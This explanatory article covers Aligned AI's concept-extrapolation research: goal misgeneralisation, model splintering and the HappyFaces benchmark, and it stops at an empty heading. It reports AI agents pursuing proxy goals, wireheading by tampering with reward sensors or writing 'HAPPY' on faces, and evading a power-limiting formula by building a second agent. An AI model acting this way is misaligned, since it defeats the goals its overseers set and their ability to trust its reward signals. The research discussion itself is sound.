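# Concept extrapolation: Aligned AI's research programme and its CoinRun claims

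## What is Aligned AI, and what problem did it set out to solve?

Aligned AI is a small company in Oxford, England. Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong founded it to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want. Its research programme, concept extrapolation, deals with a common failure in which an AI learns a goal or a category from examples that fit more than one meaning, and ends up with one that nobody intended. Aligned AI proposes that the AI should find the different meanings its examples allow, and choose among them safely or ask a person. In September 2023 the company announced that an agent built on this idea had solved a standard test of the failure in a simple video game called CoinRun.

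### The company

Armstrong had been a senior researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked on risks to human survival, including those from AI. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, gives his job at Aligned AI as "head boffin"; the press later called him chief technology officer. Gorman, the chief executive, grew up in Silicon Valley and learned to program at eight. She met Armstrong when he was giving a talk about how an AI will misjudge what a person wants if it has only the person's behaviour to go on, which became more or less the subject of the company. *Meet Rebecca Gorman, whose company, Aligned AI, is trying to match up* (Lev-Ram, 2023) quotes her saying that this meeting led to a long research collaboration and then to the business.

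Aligned AI was incorporated on 13 December 2021, according to the British company register (Companies House, *Company Overview for ALIGNED AI LIMITED (13798390)*). It launched publicly in February 2022. EA Forum's *Aligned AI*, a reference page on a discussion site for effective altruists, describes it as a benefit corporation, meaning a company with a declared public purpose alongside profit, but the register lists it as an ordinary private limited company. Thomas and Eli's 2022 survey of the field, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, put its size at two to five researchers.

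At the launch, Gorman explained why Aligned AI was a company and not a charity. When she and Armstrong were still only research partners, she would ask him how alignment research was going to get into the AIs that people were building. He would reply that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar companies would build it in, and she would ask about everybody else. They founded Aligned AI to reach those other developers. She compared the planned product to the design software that engineers use for bridges and skyscrapers, which they buy without any law requiring it because they want their bridges to stay up.

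The founding post, Armstrong's *Why I’m co-founding Aligned AI*, argued that alignment methods had to be in use across the world's algorithms before anyone developed AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can). The company would therefore begin by selling "alignment as a service for more limited AIs", and adjust its plan in response to research results and commercial opportunities. Its sales pitch was that businesses value algorithms that do not misbehave when circumstances change, and that become cautious and ask for guidance when a situation is ambiguous.

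In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in March 2022, Armstrong gave the company's view that solving value extrapolation is "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment". Value extrapolation means extending a goal, reward or preference from the setting where people defined it to a new one, as those people would want. The company's modest service does not depend on this very large claim. A method that kept a content filter or a warehouse robot working as intended in unfamiliar conditions would be worth paying for even if it didn't help with AGI, and good sales would be weak evidence that it did.

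The founders and angel investors funded Aligned AI. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, reported for Fortune that the company had just closed an angel round of $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million, or about 3% of the company. It had a patent pending on ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, its method for producing several concepts that all fit the same examples. Gorman told Kahn that she saw uses in robotics and in moderating online forums. A month earlier she had told Lev-Ram that Aligned AI had more sales inquiries than it could service, though neither article names a customer.

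EnSpire Oxford's *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*, an undated interview on an Oxford University site for entrepreneurs, lists the methods EquitAI and ClassifAI as well as ACE, and says the methods have become intellectual property, patents and products. In spring 2024 Companies House still listed Aligned AI as active, with accounts up to the end of 2022. Little about its work has surfaced since, and it is unclear whether the company was still trading in 2026.

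### Goal misgeneralisation

Aligned AI set out to fix a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralisation. It is clearest in reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward when it does well, and gradually adjusts itself to collect more. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define goal misgeneralisation as what happens when an agent in a changed environment keeps its skills but earns little reward, because it appears to be optimising a different reward from the one it trained on. They call the original reward the intended objective, and the one the agent seems to follow the behavioural objective. In CoinRun, for example, an agent rewarded for reaching a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the level learns to run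 to the right.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, the company's paper on the game, put this into a formula. Let $R$ be the true reward and $R'$ some other reward. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of training environments and $\mathcal{E}'$ the set of changed ones. A policy is a rule for choosing actions: $\pi$ is the agent's own policy, and $\pi^{R}$ is a policy that earns as much of $R$ as possible on average. The agent undergoes goal misgeneralisation if there is an $R'$ such that

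$$\text{in } \mathcal{E}:\quad \pi \approx \pi^{R} \ \text{ and }\ \pi \approx \pi^{R'}$$

$$\text{in } \mathcal{E}':\quad \pi \approx \pi^{R'} \ \text{ but }\ \pi \not\approx \pi^{R}$$

The first line covers the training environments, where the agent behaves as if it maximises both $R'$ and $R$, because maximising either one leads to the same behaviour there. The second line covers the new environments, where the agent still behaves as if it maximises $R'$ but no longer as if it maximises $R$. Someone who watched only the training runs could not tell that anything was wrong.

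The paper takes its wording from Langosco and colleagues, but their formal definition differs. They require that the policy earn low reward in the new environment, and that its behaviour there be more likely to come from a system optimising some reward than from an unoptimised mechanism, which they call a device. Calculating this requires a prior, which sets in advance how plausible each reward is as a goal. The CoinRun formula has no prior, and taken literally it covers too many cases. Suppose an agent does well in training and then flails in the new environment. One can always construct an $R'$ that deducts a point for every action except the one the agent takes. The agent maximises that reward perfectly, so it would count as a case of goal misgeneralisation. The formula works as intended only if $R'$ is something a person would recognise as a goal, such as getting to the end of the level.

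That restriction excludes a plain loss of competence from the definition. An agent that loses its competence gets stuck, or runs into a monster and dies, and achieves nothing in particular. The only risk it poses is accidents. Langosco and colleagues argue that a misgeneralised goal might be more dangerous, because an agent that capably pursues the wrong thing can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

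Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct. This distinguishes it from specification gaming, in which designers write the wrong reward and the AI exploits it. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for the weight of dust it picks up might tip the dust out and collect it again. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. In training, it shares the space with an expert that does so, and it learns that following the expert earns reward. When the researchers replace the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent follows that instead and collects penalties, even though it can observe that its reward is negative. The reward was correct, but during training an agent could earn it equally well by tracking the order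 or by following its companion.

Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in Gopher, a language model. They gave it ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x+y-3, each with two unknowns. In every example, the model asked the user for the missing values before answering. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it still asked the user a question, such as "What's 6?", before answering.

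Newer language models still show this kind of failure. In one 2026 experiment, researchers gave a model two sets of questions that were identical except for a trigger string at the start. Reinforcement learning on either set reduced performance on the other to zero. The researchers had built the model to be fragile in this way, so the result shows that a model can succeed in training and completely fail to generalise, but not how often this happens without such a setup.

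### Huskies on snow, lions on sand

Aligned AI's first concrete version of the problem involved only image classification, with no agent or reward. In the set-up Thomas and Eli describe, someone trains a classifier to tell huskies from lions, using pictures in which every husky stands on snow and every lion in the desert. Two rules fit the labels "husky" and "lion" without error, one based on the animal and the other on the ground.

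| Picture | In the training data? | Answer by animal | Answer by background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky on snow | Yes | Husky | Husky |
| Lion on sand | Yes | Lion | Lion |
| Husky on sand | No | Husky | Lion |
| Lion on snow | No | Lion | Husky |

This is a complete spurious correlation, meaning that two features always occur together in the labelled data, so the labels cannot show which one was meant. If one picture in a hundred showed a husky on a beach, the background rule would get that picture wrong, and its label would be evidence against the rule. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), a machine-learning paper from outside Aligned AI, also studied this condition, running tests on photographs of celebrities with four different pairs of completely correlated attributes.

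The natural reaction is to collect more pictures. More pictures of the same kind do nothing, and Bayes' rule gives the reason. Write $D$ for the labels on the training pictures. After seeing them, the odds between the two rules are

$$\frac{P(\text{animal}\mid D)}{P(\text{background}\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid \text{animal})}{P(D\mid \text{background})}\times\frac{P(\text{animal})}{P(\text{background})}$$

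Both rules predict every label correctly, so the first fraction on the right equals one, whether there are ten pictures or ten million. The final odds therefore equal the starting odds, and any reason to prefer one rule must come from something other than the labels.

In practice it comes from the training process. Trained networks tend to rely on the feature that fits the labels and is easiest for them to use, which is known as simplicity bias. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the whole problem to this bias, saying that the data do not pin down the intended goal and the AI selects the simplest goal that fits. A person sees the husky first, but a network may well find the snow easier, because snow is a large white area that looks much the same in every picture, while a husky can sit, run or face away from the camera.

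Langosco and colleagues tested a choice of this sort. They trained an agent in mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes containing a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. Colour and shape had always gone together in training, but now the agent had to pick one. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time over 102 trials. Neither choice was a mistake according to the training reward. The agent had a preference for colour that its designers had not put there and could not have detected from its training score.

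They also suggest that a stand-in goal can be easier to learn because it may be rewarded more often. They compare this to evolution, which selects for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love, partly because people eat every day and have children rarely.

Data of a different kind does help. In principle, one labelled picture of a husky on sand is enough to rule out the background rule, which would mislabel it. Counterexamples also help in real training, though less neatly. Langosco and colleagues got much better behaviour in CoinRun when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to cope with coins anywhere. Counterexamples helped less in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained agents to find a piece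 of cheese that always lay in the top right corner, and then let its position vary within a region around that corner. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. So an incomplete correlation can still mislead an agent, and a few counterexamples may not correct it.

Designers also have to know which counterexamples to collect. With huskies and lions, anyone can see that the background might change, and a few photographs from a zoo would fix the problem. For a system that will meet situations its designers never pictured, somebody would have to guess in advance which features will stop occurring together, find examples, and label them correctly. Armstrong told AXRP that perfect training data will never exist and that the aim is to manage without it. Aligned AI's approach was to use examples without labels. Unlabelled pictures of huskies on sand still show that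 the animal and background can vary separately, and a system that notices this has grounds to consider two meanings of "husky" instead of one.

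## What are model splintering and concept extrapolation?

Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping. A stopped heart was easy to detect, and it occurred together with everything else people meant by death. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart without killing the patient. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer on the programme's ideas, describes an imaginary police AI that still uses the old definition and so arrests heart transplant surgeons.

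The old definition of death used one of several features that had always occurred together, and it worked until they no longer did. Armstrong calls this model splintering, which happens when concepts that were valid in one model of the world break down as the AI moves to another. The husky on sand is a small example. Concept extrapolation repairs the concept by extending it to the new setting as its users would want. Doctors and lawyers mostly switched to defining death as brain death, and they would have to change the definition again if someone learned to rebuild brains.

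Franklin and colleagues hold that every human concept outside mathematics is a bundle of this kind. *Reward splintering for AI design*, an essay from the same programme, gives the example of happiness, which bundles together a sense of well-being, certain brain chemicals, smiling, and telling a survey "I am happy". Someone with frozen face muscles can be happy without smiling, and a program that endlessly prints "I am happy" presumably isn't happy. People who cannot form new memories are a harder case. Giving their condition a separate name does little harm if "happiness" is only a description. But if an AI's job is to increase happiness, a definition that leaves these people out allows it to sacrifice their happiness to its other aims.

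### The formal picture

Armstrong set out the theory in a long essay in 2020. Much theoretical work on AI starts from an ideal reasoner that already considers every possible world. When such a reasoner moves from Newton's physics to quantum mechanics, it updates its probabilities as it would after any observation, and the calculation doesn't show where an old concept stopped making sense. Armstrong wanted to study that point directly, as a step from one imperfect model to another.

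In his formalism a model has three parts:

$$M=\{F,E,Q\}$$

$F$ is a set of features. $E$ is the set of environments the model covers, each a combination of feature values. $Q$ is a probability distribution, where $Q(E_1\mid E_2)$ is the probability that the environment is in the set $E_1$, given that it is in the set $E_2$. In a model of an ideal gas, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas. $E$ covers ordinary conditions, and $Q$ expresses the gas law, which can be used to predict any one feature from the other three.

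A second model $M^*=\{F^*,E^*,Q^*\}$ is a refinement of $M$ if it covers everything $M$ covers and does at least as well by some standard, such as accuracy. The van der Waals equation refines the ideal gas law by adding a feature for the space that the molecules take up. "A litre of gas" then becomes a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on. To compare the two models, Armstrong uses a map $q$ that turns new environments back into old ones by dropping the extra features. It applies to $E^*_0$, the part of $E^*$ that corresponds to the old environments. The new model's predictions, put in the old terms, are

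$$Q^*_0(E_1\mid E_2)=Q^*\big(q^{-1}(E_1)\mid q^{-1}(E_2)\big)$$

where $q^{-1}(E_1)$ means all the new environments that look like $E_1$ once the extra features are gone. $M^*$ counts as a refinement if $Q^*_0$ is at least as good as $Q$.

Now suppose people gave the AI a reward $R$ in terms of the old features. A version of it for the new features, which Armstrong calls a refactoring, is any reward $R^*$ such that

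$$R^*(e^*)=R\big(q(e^*)\big)\quad\text{for every } e^* \text{ in } E^*_0$$

This equation constrains $R^*$ only on environments that correspond to old ones. Elsewhere in $E^*$, the new reward can take any value. The refinement splinters the reward when several reasonable refactorings give different values there.

*Reward splintering for AI design* illustrates this with an example, simplified here. An AI interacts with people one at a time, and afterwards each person can click to say whether they are happy with the interaction. Let $c=1$ if someone clicks "happy" and $c=0$ otherwise. The AI's first model has only this feature, and its reward is $R=c$. Later the model gains a second feature, $s$, which is 1 if the person smiles and 0 otherwise. Suppose that in training, the people who smiled were exactly those who clicked "happy".

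| Click $c$ | Smile $s$ | In the training data? | Reward if clicks count | Reward if smiles count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | No | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | No | 0 | 1 |

$E^*_0$ contains only the two training rows, so $R^*=c$, $R^*=s$ and any weighted average of them are all refactorings. The AI can no longer tell which feature the reward was for, but this does no harm while it meets only those two rows, because every refactoring leads to the same behaviour. The reward splinters when the other rows become possible, such as when a bored visitor clicks at random or someone smiles and leaves without touching the survey.

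The order of the steps matters. Suppose the AI had first applied its click-only model in the wider world and learned to detect smiles afterwards. The bored visitor would already be among the old environments, with a reward of 1, so the equation would force $R^*=c$ and the AI would find no ambiguity. Armstrong concludes that an AI should look for splintering by going back to its model of the training environment, rather than starting from a reward it has already extended to a new environment.

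Splintering also comes in degrees. Let $V(R)$ be the most reward $R$ that the AI can expect under its best policy, and give each candidate $R_i$ a weight $w_i$, which is higher if the candidate fits the labelled data well and is simple. One measure of splintering is

$$\sum_i w_i\,V(R_i)\;-\;V\Big(\sum_i w_i R_i\Big)$$

The first term is what the AI could achieve if it pursued each candidate separately, and the second is what a single policy can achieve for the mixture. For example, clicks and smiles might each have a weight of one half. If some policy reliably produces both, both terms equal 1 and the gap is zero. If the AI can get a click or a smile but not both, the first term is still 1 but the second falls to one half. The AI could infer from a large gap that it has to choose between meanings.

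### Too many candidates

As it stands, the definition is far too broad. The reward "Count happy clicks, except from one particular visitor next Tuesday" also fits the training data, so any change would count as splintering any reward. Armstrong therefore counts only "natural" refactorings, which roughly match the old reward on $E^*_0$ and have a simple definition. He acknowledges that "roughly" and "simple" are loose terms, and that simplicity depends on how features are defined, for example as temperature or as the deviation from standard temperature. An unnatural exception can also be correct. One reader of the essay gave the example of a factory robot that sorts red cubes from blue eggs. If a manager keeps one of each in a display case for visitors, the robot should leave those two alone.

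Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pressed Armstrong on the same difficulty. The Bitcoin blockchain reaches a new length almost every day, so one candidate for a person's preferences is to value money until the chain reaches a certain length, and poverty after that. Armstrong answered that for every candidate that flips like this, another starts to care twice as much, so the oddities cancel out. Filan asked why the ordinary candidate and its exact opposite would not cancel too, leaving the AI with no preferences at all. Armstrong then appealed to a prior over preferences, which he would base partly on simplicity, and partly on the fact that human values don't reverse for no reason and that people would say they don't want them to. The formalism can therefore describe an ambiguity, but reducing it to a manageable size still requires someone to supply knowledge of human beings.

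Armstrong has modest hopes for the mathematics. The first formal version, *Model splintering formalism*, was replaced by one in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures and the maps between them. In slides published by the Topos Institute, a mathematics research centre, Armstrong listed its weak points, including that the features fit poorly into category theory and that transitions between models are not easy to understand. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, by a trained category theorist, considered whether the theory could yield results about splintering. Armstrong told AXRP that the formalism is so general that he can easily build toy cases where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails. He did not know whether it was useful except as a tool for thinking, and expected experiments to settle that.

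### Four terms

In 2022 Armstrong and Gorman separated four ideas that they had been running together.

| | Any concept or feature | A goal, reward or preference |
|---|---|---|
| The breakdown | Model splintering | Value splintering |
| The repair | Concept extrapolation | Value extrapolation |

Value splintering occurs when the concepts in a goal splinter. Suppose an AI's goal is to lower atmospheric carbon dioxide, and its reward comes from a network of sensors. If the AI learns to tamper with the sensors, the readings no longer track the gas, and the goal has splintered. A commenter on the 2020 essay suggested preventing this by defining rewards only in terms of sensor readings and commands to the machinery, which keep their meaning when the rest of the AI's model changes. The reward would then stay well defined, but in this example the AI would be rewarded for good readings even if carbon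 dioxide didn't fall.

A concept can splinter even when it is nobody's goal. Some safety proposals limit how much power an AI can gain, using a formula that matches the ordinary idea of power in typical situations. Armstrong constructed a case in which an AI pursuing some other goal gets around one such formula by building a second agent. The formula then no longer matches the ordinary idea of power, and fixing that mismatch would be concept extrapolation.

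Armstrong told AXRP that these terms apply on a continuum from a repainted car, which is obviously still a car, to a complete change in physics. Some old concepts have a single successor, as the concept of energy did after relativity. Temperature has two, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of being hot or cold. The ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no real successor in modern physics, though the prediction that a rock thrown into a pond will sink still holds.

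Franklin and colleagues also conclude that an AI would have to keep learning after its release because the world keeps changing. They say policymakers should require regular tests on data that differ noticeably from the training set.

### Generate, then choose

Under the programme's plan, the AI first generates the extrapolations that fit its reward data. It then picks a safe one, either by asking people or by acting cautiously across the whole set. Franklin and colleagues mention a medical case where this would have helped. A classifier that seemed good at finding collapsed lungs in X-rays turned out to be finding chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. With this approach, the system would have produced a collapsed-lung detector and a drain detector, and asked its programmers which they wanted.

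Most of the company's early work went into generating candidates. Armstrong explained why to AXRP, using the example of an AI that gets its reward from videos of happy people. It might want to make people happy or to fill the universe with videos. The videos fit the reward data best, since the reward came from them. But Armstrong said that if the AI is even hesitating between the two goals, most of the problem is solved, because it can be cautious or someone can tell it the answer. He called asking people a stopgap for today's systems and didn't expect it to work for much more capable ones.

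He is optimistic because he thinks an AI with a good model of the world would find "real people being happy" fairly easily, since real people explain the videos much better than share prices or the moons of Jupiter do. He said he had not proved this. If he is wrong and the AI misses that meaning, the second step cannot recover it, because it only chooses from the meanings already on the list.

The AI also needs some way to decide which differences deserve a separate candidate. Armstrong's example was a picture with one handwritten digit above another, where two zeros have the label "zero" and two ones the label "one". A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use hundreds, such as the upper left curve of the top zero. Unlabelled pictures narrow this down. If many of them show a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom.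 If they mix the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the useful features are different. Armstrong said this insight came from practical work on images. It also implies that the AI will treat two features as one if they never separate in the unlabelled data, however much their difference may matter later.

### The AI chief executive and its teddies

The programmers know the right answer in the husky and chest drain examples, but Stuart Armstrong devised a thought experiment that has none. A company trains an AI chief executive to maximise its share price, using examples of good and bad business decisions. The AI avoids obvious failures such as hacking the stock ticker. Instead it moves the company into making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, that act as assistants and companions. It hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting,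 and it has planned everything that follows. The public reacts badly, the government bans further production, and the company shuts down for good. The shareholders now own the only such teddies in existence. They gain prestige from them, find them excellent listeners, and become more popular because the teddies run their social media accounts so well.

The share price no longer reflects the shareholders' benefit, since the price is now zero but they have still gained something. That is surprising but not morally difficult. Someone could try to put a value on owning a teddy and compare it with the value of the lost shares.

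Whether anyone should make the teddies is a different sort of question, because most people have no settled view on it and would reason by analogy, perhaps with pets, servants or other uses of human tissue. Armstrong writes that he could support or oppose making them depending on the circumstances, and that a person's verdict may depend on which analogy comes to mind first. On this view, people have no hidden answer for the AI to discover. Asking more questions helps when people have a preference they haven't described in enough detail, but if they haven't formed one yet, the way the question is phrased may determine their answer.

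Armstrong's argument works whether or not there are moral facts. Even people who believe in them have not produced a complete moral system that anyone could program, so the AI has to start from partial rules and extend them. He asks only that the extension be "non-stupid", as human ones mostly are. His favourite evidence, which he gave to AXRP, is the path from the declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The example is encouraging, but the people who now judge it a success grew up with the values it produced. Armstrong also concedes that people are more likely than AIs to extend their values into something actively evil.

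### Is extrapolation necessary for alignment?

Armstrong argues that a superintelligent AI could not avoid cases like the teddies. Even if it set up the cheapest company it could, an employee might spend their salary on making such teddies. The AI would foresee this and have to decide whether avoiding that person was worth the extra cost.

The same reasoning applies to an AI whose builders only want it to finish a narrow task without doing anything drastic. Any task will affect the world, so the AI needs to know which effects are large or dangerous, and that depends on what people care about. Its work might move enough mass to alter the planets' orbits a billion years from now. Measured by mass, killing every human would be a trivial change in comparison. An AI therefore needs human values even to recognise a small side effect, and it needs to extend those values to situations nobody has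 considered. This is why the company claims that value extrapolation is necessary for alignment.

The programme's researchers also claim that most other alignment problems are splintering under different names. Franklin and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation, wireheading (in which an AI seizes control of its own reward signal) and Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim at it. In each, a link that held in one setting breaks in another. Armstrong wrote in 2020 that he could connect almost every recent piece on AI safety to this idea, but warned that "cure-alls cure nothing". The warning is fair, because a shared description does not show that one method would fix all these problems. When Filan asked whether one would, Armstrong called that a practical question that he couldn't yet answer.

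Two other alignment researchers, Steven Byrnes and Rohin Shah, doubted that an AI needs so much. Byrnes proposed an AI that acts only in ways people would recognise as acceptable, and otherwise does nothing. Shah proposed an AI that behaves like a well-motivated assistant, explaining the options and asking the person what they want. If the person's answer would depend on how the AI phrased the question, it would ask how they wanted to be asked.

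Armstrong replied to both in *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*. Against Byrnes, he imagined an AI that makes an ordinary-looking video to persuade someone of something reasonable. The video's colour scheme happens to hypnotise that particular viewer, an effect that depends on superhuman knowledge. Byrnes answered that he meant the AI to check the plan as the AI itself understood it, including the hypnosis, and not merely as an observer would see it. That seems to deal with the example, provided the AI has learned the right concept of "acceptable".

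Armstrong argued against Shah that "well-motivated" assumes most of what is in dispute. An AI should not ask permission every time it moves six centimetres to the right, but it should ask if there is a cat between it and the wall. To know which questions matter, it must already understand a good deal about what people value. A commenter objected that a human can help a friend without knowing how the friend's values would extend to every strange situation. Armstrong thought this works because both share a human understanding of minds, and that the same person could not safely help a sufficiently strange alien.

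By this stage, Armstrong and Shah disagreed about less than the word "necessary" suggests. Armstrong accepts that an AI can be aligned without knowing all of human values, if it knows enough to work out the rest as needed, and Shah accepts that it needs some knowledge of them. They still disagree about how much an AI must know about human values before it can ask good questions.

### One problem or two?

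A commenter on the 2020 essay objected that Armstrong had combined two different problems. Suppose a classifier trained on black cats and white dogs learns to go by colour. It then misclassifies a white cat. The input is unfamiliar, but the classifier's model of the world, including its features and probabilities, is the same as before. The commenter would reserve "splintering" for changes that a learning system makes to its own concepts, and added that most neural networks have a fixed set of features and change only their parameters.

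The distinction affects prevention. To protect a classifier from unfamiliar inputs, engineers can control what reaches it or build an alarm that detects when the inputs drift. To protect an AI from changes in its own concepts, they would have to alter how it learns. Armstrong asked why the difference mattered, since lessons from one case might apply to the other. He was mainly interested in what an AI can do on its own once it suspects a problem, preferably without being switched off. The commenter agreed that the remedies at that point might be much the same.

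The formalism covers both cases. A model includes its set of environments, so adding white cats changes the model even if every feature stays the same. But such a broad definition makes it easy to mistake evidence about one problem for evidence about the other. Success with white cats or huskies on sand would show that a system can handle unfamiliar inputs described by familiar features, but not that an AI's goals survive when it replaces the concepts they depend on, which is the case that matters most to Armstrong's argument about superintelligence. Filan similarly suggested on AXRP that a very capable AI might pose problems that never arise with images. Armstrong answered that nobody should trust a method with such an AI merely because it works on images. He wanted the image experiments to help him build a theory, which he said would have to be solid enough to justify using the method.

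## What does the HappyFaces benchmark measure?

HappyFaces measures how well an algorithm can separate two features that always go together in its labelled examples, and how few pictures where the two conflict it needs to do so. Each picture shows a face, smiling or not, with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. Aligned AI released the set in 2022 as a public test based on its image experiments. In *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, the post announcing the test, Aligned AI invited other researchers to beat its scores.

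### The pictures and the task

| Set | What it contains | How entrants may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled | Smiling faces with "HAPPY", non-smiling faces with "SAD" | Training, with labels |
| Unlabelled | All four combinations of face and word | Training, without labels |
| Validation | All four combinations in equal numbers | Checking the result |

The company also kept back a test set with a similar make-up to the validation set.

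An ordinary network will probably classify faces by the word, which is more prominent than a smile, so it will label an unsmiling face marked "HAPPY" as happy. If its builders wanted it to recognise emotions, this is goal misgeneralisation. Aligned AI also likens it to wireheading. An AI that used such a classifier to judge whether it was making people happy could get a perfect result by writing "HAPPY" on them.

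The builders might instead have wanted a program that reads text, in which case "sad" would be wrong and the expression would be the distraction. Entrants therefore have to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word. They can train on the unlabelled pictures, but they aren't told, directly or indirectly, which of the four combinations of expression and word any picture shows.

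The company ultimately wants an AI that can extrapolate its own goals, for example when it has only dealt with adults and then meets a baby. HappyFaces simplifies this in three ways. It uses a classifier instead of an agent with a goal, the algorithm retrains once on a whole batch of pictures instead of learning continually, and asking a person one question is enough to choose between the two classifiers.

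In a footnote, the company contrasts the task with ideal Bayesian reasoning, which would include both rules from the start, and with standard training, which would produce only one. On HappyFaces, an algorithm has to generate the second rule when the unlabelled pictures make it relevant.

### The mix rate

The conflicting pictures are smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling faces marked "HAPPY". The mix rate is their share of a dataset. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, later gave a formal definition, which for two concepts $C_1$ and $C_2$ comes to

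$$r = P\big(C_1(x)\neq C_2(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is a picture drawn at random from the unlabelled data. If smiles and frowns are equally common, and so are the two words, the correlation between expression and word is $1-2r$. It is 1 when no pictures conflict, 0.8 at a mix rate of 10%, and zero at 50%, where the word says nothing about the face.

A low mix rate makes the task harder, most obviously because fewer pictures show that the two features can vary separately. In 1,000 unlabelled pictures with a mix rate of 10%, only 100 do. An algorithm could easily mistake those for noise, such as badly lit faces or misread half-smiles.

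Algorithms that look for two classifiers by making their answers differ also need some idea of how much the answers should differ. DivDis, the algorithm from *Diversify and Disambiguate*, pushes its classifiers towards statistically independent answers on the unlabelled data. With evenly balanced features, independent answers agree half the time. At a mix rate of 10%, however, a perfect expression classifier and a perfect text classifier agree on 90% of the pictures, so DivDis penalises the correct pair and pushes the classifiers towards extra disagreements that are mistakes. Daniels and colleagues proved that for balanced features, the correct pair gets the best possible value of DivDis's independence measure only when the mix rate is exactly 50%.

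Low mix rates also matter more in practice because an AI that needs thousands of conflicting cases before it notices an ambiguity may already have acted wrongly in many of them. The company's eventual aim is to detect the ambiguity from one picture, or even from a picture the AI has only predicted it might see.

### Two scores, and a floor of 0.75

HappyFaces has two official scores. One is the lowest mix rate at which an algorithm's performance passes 0.9, meaning that the expression classifier and the text classifier each get more than 90% of the test pictures right. The other is the average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%. If $s(r)$ is the performance at mix rate $r$, this second score is

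$$A=\frac{1}{0.3}\int_0^{0.3}s(r)\,dr$$

It is the area under the performance curve, scaled so that a perfect algorithm gets 1.

These numbers look better than they are, because an algorithm can reach 0.75 without separating the features at all. Aligned AI warns that "mostly random behaviour" is enough. The arithmetic is simple. In half of the validation pictures the face and the word match, and anything that has learned the labelled data gets those right. In the other half, "happy" is correct for one classifier and wrong for the other, and so is "sad". If both classifiers give the same answer, exactly one of them is right, whichever answer it is. The average is therefore

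$$\tfrac12\times 1+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=0.75$$

Several kinds of failure lead to the same figure.

| What the two classifiers do | Expression score | Text score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read the word | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Both read the face | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Both guess whenever face and word conflict | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| One answers "happy" if either sign is present, the other only if both are | 75% | 75% | 75% |
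| One reads the face, the other reads the word | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two classifiers in the fourth row fit every label and disagree on every conflicting picture, as the correct pair do. But neither has learned a feature that a person would name, and they score no better than guessing. So producing two rules that disagree on the conflicting pictures is not enough for an algorithm to do well on HappyFaces.

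The 0.9 threshold applies to each classifier, so it is stricter than requiring an average of 0.9. A pair that scored 1.0 and 0.85 would average 0.925 and still fail.

### The company's results

Aligned AI compared DivDis with two algorithms of its own, "extrapolate" and "extrapolate low data". The second, a variant tuned for low mix rates, gave the best results so far, with 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and an area of 0.903.

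With the floor at 0.75, a score of 0.925 is 70% of the way from no separation to perfect separation, and 0.903 is about 61% of the way. If the classifiers made no mistakes on the matching pictures, an average of 0.925 means they got 85% of the conflicting ones right, where guessing would get 50%. This is a clear success at separating the features, but the classifiers still got about one in seven of the conflicting pictures wrong, and those are the pictures the benchmark is designed to test.

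Some of the shortfall in the area score arises because the range starts at a mix rate of 0%, where the unlabelled set has no conflicting pictures and so provides no evidence of a second rule. If an algorithm scored 0.75 there, improved in a straight line to 0.925 at 10%, and averaged 0.936 from 10% to 30%, its area would be 0.903. More than half of the shortfall would come from mix rates below 10%.

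The comparison with DivDis is harder to interpret. The company acknowledged that DivDis works best at a mix rate near 50%, but both of the company's scores reward low mix rates, and the area score stops at 30%. There were good practical reasons for that choice, but the company picked the range, built a variant to suit it, and ran the rival algorithm itself. Its own method was still unpublished, so other researchers could try to beat the scores but could not check how the company got them.

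Later tests support the part of the result about mix rates. In a 2025 paper, Daniels and colleagues varied the mix rate from 10% to 100% on six other datasets. DivDis did best at 50% and worse at lower and higher rates. A version of ACE that assumed at least 10% of examples would conflict beat every other method when the true rate was 10%, though its accuracy fell as the rate rose. This is good evidence that an algorithm designed for scarce conflicts can beat DivDis when conflicts are scarce. It doesn't confirm the figures of 0.925 and 0.903, because the paper has no HappyFaces results.

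### Did anyone beat the scores?

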